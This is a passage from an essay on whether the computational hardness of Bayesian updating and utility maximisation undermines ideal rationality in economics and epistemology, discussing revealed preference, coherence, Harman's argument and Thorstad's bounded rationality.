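*A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2011) provides a mathematical defence of this kind for consumer theory. The theory holds that shoppers buy whatever gives them the highest utility within their budget. Finding that purchase can be computationally hard, as in the knapsack problem. But an economist observes only the purchases, and the theory doesn't specify the utility function. In *Complexity and economics* (2011), the same researchers show that if some utility function explains a shopper's purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise for every budget.

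We can see how this is possible from a simplified version:

1. Take a record of a hundred purchases and rank the bundles of goods, so that each bundle is above every other one that the shopper could have afforded when buying it.
2. Imagine a second shopper who goes down this list and buys the first bundle they can afford.
3. The second shopper makes the same hundred purchases, using at most a hundred price checks for each.

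The second shopper also maximises a utility function, in which a basket is worth as much as the highest-ranked bundle it contains. So we can't tell from the record whether the first shopper solved a hard problem or followed a list.

The ranking in step 1 exists only if the purchases are consistent. Suppose someone buys one apple and four loaves when apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and then buys four apples and one loaf when the prices are reversed. Each time they spend $9 when the other bundle would have cost $6. A ranking would have to place each bundle above the other, which is impossible.

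This is a good reply to anyone who rejects consumer theory just because maximising utility is hard. It works because the economist can choose the utility function after seeing the data. But in Murawski and Bossaerts' knapsack experiment, the researchers set the payoffs themselves, and people found the best set of items in only 37% of attempts, a clear sign that hardness affected their choices. An easy utility function that fits a shopper's past purchases may also predict different purchases from the hard one under a new budget.

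The defence is weaker still for learning in markets. In Bhattacharya's example, the market maker that dropped growth behaved as if it were certain that its customer had no information. An observer could treat that certainty as its prior and call its behaviour consistent, even though it lost every trade. Models of trading usually need more than a prior that fits the behaviour. They assume that traders already know facts such as how likely their customers are to be informed, and the consumer theorem doesn't show that these facts are easy to learn from data.

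Results about single consumers may not carry over to games either. In *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory*, Galambos (2019) proves that checking whether observed choices in games fit Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, is NP-complete. Even an economist who wants only an "as if" explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether one exists.

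### The ideal as a target

An agent that can't reach the ideal might still try to get as close as it can. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) separates two versions of this idea. Robert Pasnau starts from the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, then considers how much of it we can expect in ordinary life. Thorstad prefers to start from a standard such as accuracy or expected payoff, then look for the available procedure that best meets it.

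Suppose someone has to say what kind of tree they see in the distance. Given time, they could go through most of what they remember about the trees in the area, and Pasnau's ideal might require this. Relying on the first tree that comes to mind is about as far from that ideal as possible. But if time is short, it may be the best procedure by Thorstad's standard, just as taking a single sample was best for the earlier agent.

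An agent that uses more of the evidence comes closer to the ideal Bayesian procedure, but if it still imitates only part of that procedure, its predictions can get worse. In Bhattacharya's market, a dealer who tracked regulation and supply predicted less well than one who tracked only growth.

Some philosophers say agents should instead aim to be as coherent as possible. Thorstad cites work by Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona as an example. Coherence comes in degrees. The agent in the first section was 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation, so it was certain to lose $5 on a pair of bets. If it were 26% confident in the negation, it would lose only $1.

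It can be hard to become more coherent, though, because fixing one conflict can create another. Suppose a trader has these beliefs about a share:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| It will rise | 60% |
| It won't rise | 40% |
| It will rise and there will be good news | 50% |
| It will rise without good news | 30% |

The last two beliefs imply an 80% chance of a rise. If the trader raises the first figure to 80%, the first two probabilities add up to 120%. A better repair is easy to find here, but in general even checking for coherence is NP-hard, because an agent that is certain of every clause in a 3-SAT formula has coherent beliefs exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

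Coherence can also conflict with accuracy. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. A bounded agent may similarly do better with two accurate models that contradict each other than with one coherent model that predicts badly.

The ideal Bayesian model is a useful target when getting closer to it is guaranteed to bring most of the benefit. Liu's sampling method has such a guarantee if there are few possible signals. Without one, an agent has more reason to compare its procedures by their results.

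### The ideal as a standard for judging agents

Savage was mainly interested in this third use. Anyone who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Nobody can, but we still use logic to find mistakes in our beliefs. Savage wanted to use his own axioms in the same way, to check his decisions for consistency. According to Binmore, he did so when he found that his answers to a puzzle posed by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent, and he revised them.

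This modest use is still possible in a rich environment, because an agent can correct the inconsistencies it finds even if it cannot find them all. Some will show up only after a long calculation.

Judging an agent by the exact posterior is more demanding, because the judge has to know the posterior. But the judge may have more time than the agent, like a researcher who studies a market maker's quotes afterwards. Experimenters can also choose problems small enough for them to solve exactly. So an environment can be rich for the agent but sparse for the judge, and the ideal is then still a useful benchmark.

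A strategy can be judged by its results even when nobody can compute the posterior. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that strategies are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their success depends on how well they fit the environment. They describe a computer tournament in which ten strategies for playing games competed in 969 environments. One was the Nash equilibrium, which is optimal only if the opponent also plays it. Another took the action with the highest average payoff, assuming that the opponent chose at random. The organisers could score both from their payoffs, without working out what an ideal player would believe about each opponent.

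An agent's results can also reveal a failure that a test of consistency would miss. *Rationality of Belief* gives the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. If he acts consistently on this belief, he satisfies Savage's axioms, however wrong he may be.

### Harman's combinatorial argument

The philosopher Gilbert Harman took computational hardness as a reason to reject the Bayesian standard altogether. In *Change in View* (1986), he argued that people should mostly treat belief as all or nothing and not try to update degrees of belief. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman objected that updating requires prior probabilities for an enormous number of combinations of beliefs and possible evidence, too many for anyone to store.

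*Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) reconstructs the calculation. Under the standard formula, updating one of n beliefs appears to take 2ⁿ additions, and the agent also needs a probability for each combination of beliefs. For fifty beliefs, a table of these probabilities would take up about 9 petabytes at eight bytes each.

Millgram replies that Harman has considered only the general case, which includes the worst one. Most beliefs bear on each other only indirectly. Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery store matter to his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there and it might be a forgery. Once he is sure the newspaper is genuine, he can ignore the store. A Bayesian network records such facts compactly. If each of fifty beliefs has at most two parents, 200 numbers are enough.

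This answers Harman's point about storage, but only part of his point about computation. A network whose nodes have few parents can still be hard to query, as the rebuilt version of Cooper's network showed. Millgram's argument that updating is fast relies on networks shaped like trees, and whether people's beliefs form anything like a tree is an empirical question. A single discovery, such as learning that the grocer works for a foreign ministry, can connect parts of the network that used to be separate.

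Harman's own proposal may be no easier. He wanted people to make their beliefs more coherent, so that the beliefs support each other better. Millgram suggests measuring this by how reliably one belief supports another through all the chains of reasons between them. Suppose two separate chains run from A to B, each with two links that hold 90% of the time. Each chain holds with probability 0.81, so the probability that at least one holds is 1 − 0.19², or about 96%. In a large network the chains share links, so their probabilities can't be combined this way, and the general problem is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Millgram treats this conclusion as tentative because Harman never defined coherence precisely.

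Millgram also denies that the form of argument is valid. One method being too hard doesn't make its rival the rational one, and the rival may be just as hard. He suggests that choosing a method by its difficulty makes sense for someone designing a machine, but not for the machine itself.

### Does "ought" imply "can compute"?

Harman's argument relies on the principle that nobody is required to do what they can't do. Defenders of ideal epistemology can reply that an ideal isn't a set of instructions. Ralph Wedgwood, for example, describes rational probabilities by imagining an angel inside the thinker's head who knows the thinker's mental states and does all the calculations.

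Thorstad describes two ways to reconcile the ideal Bayesian model with bounded rationality. On the weaker view, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment. On the stronger view, which he favours, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on an agent's limits. We don't have a separate standard of rational action for people who could lift five-ton boulders, so we shouldn't need one for people with unlimited computing power.

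Jennifer Carr objects that a bounded theory needs some way to decide which limits count. Slow processing and a small memory seem to excuse a mistake, while wishful thinking and an inflated view of one's own driving don't. She doubts there is a principled line between them. Thorstad answers by holding fixed the agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory counts as a limit because its capacity is fixed, but an agent can be criticized for using a bad heuristic that it could replace.

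In a sparse environment with three variables, Bhattacharya's market maker can't be blamed for dropping one if it can handle only two. But if it can see what the asset turned out to be worth, it could compare the three possible pairs and discover that growth is worth keeping, so dropping growth would be a blameworthy mistake. In a rich environment with a hundred variables, an agent that can handle only ten may be unable to work out which ten are best, so the same mistake can be excusable.

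"Ought" plausibly implies "can compute" when we tell an agent which procedure to follow. Anyone can turn the dial of a safe to the right six digits, but we can't require someone who doesn't know them to open it on the first try. Similarly, a trader could happen to hold the correct posterior without having any feasible way to find it. A belief reached by the best available procedure still isn't necessarily rational, because on Thorstad's principle of level separation we evaluate procedures and beliefs separately.

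### Do asymptotic results apply to finite agents?

Strictly speaking, the hardness theorems imply nothing about any real agent, because they describe what happens as problem size grows without limit. For any fixed size, someone could in principle prepare a table of all the answers for the agent to look up.

But the table of answers would be far too large to build, because there are about 10⁷¹ different 3-SAT formulas with ten variables and forty clauses. Checking all 1,024 assignments for any one formula, however, is trivial.

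As noted earlier, Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that polynomial-time procedures have usually been the practical ones. NP-hardness is therefore a reason to expect difficulty as problems grow, but it doesn't prove that a particular trader will have any.

For finite agents, Millgram distinguishes problems that are hard in practice, which a bigger computer that one could buy would solve, from problems that are hard in principle, which even a computer the size of the universe wouldn't solve. If such a computer had 10⁸⁰ processors, each doing a billion steps per second since the Big Bang, it could have searched about 2³⁵⁴ combinations by now. Exhaustive search over 400 two-valued variables means checking 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, so it is out of reach for any agent, and this follows from arithmetic without any theorem about limits.

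However, the arithmetic covers only exhaustive search, and a network of 400 variables might have a low treewidth. To show that a particular agent can't update in time, a critic has to compare the agent's deadline with the number of steps the best procedures available to it would take. The asymptotic theorems count against the broader claim that one fast procedure gives exact Bayesian posteriors in every environment, however large. An economist who models a specific market with ideal Bayesians doesn't have to make that claim, but does have to explain how traders could know or learn the structure that makes their calculations short.
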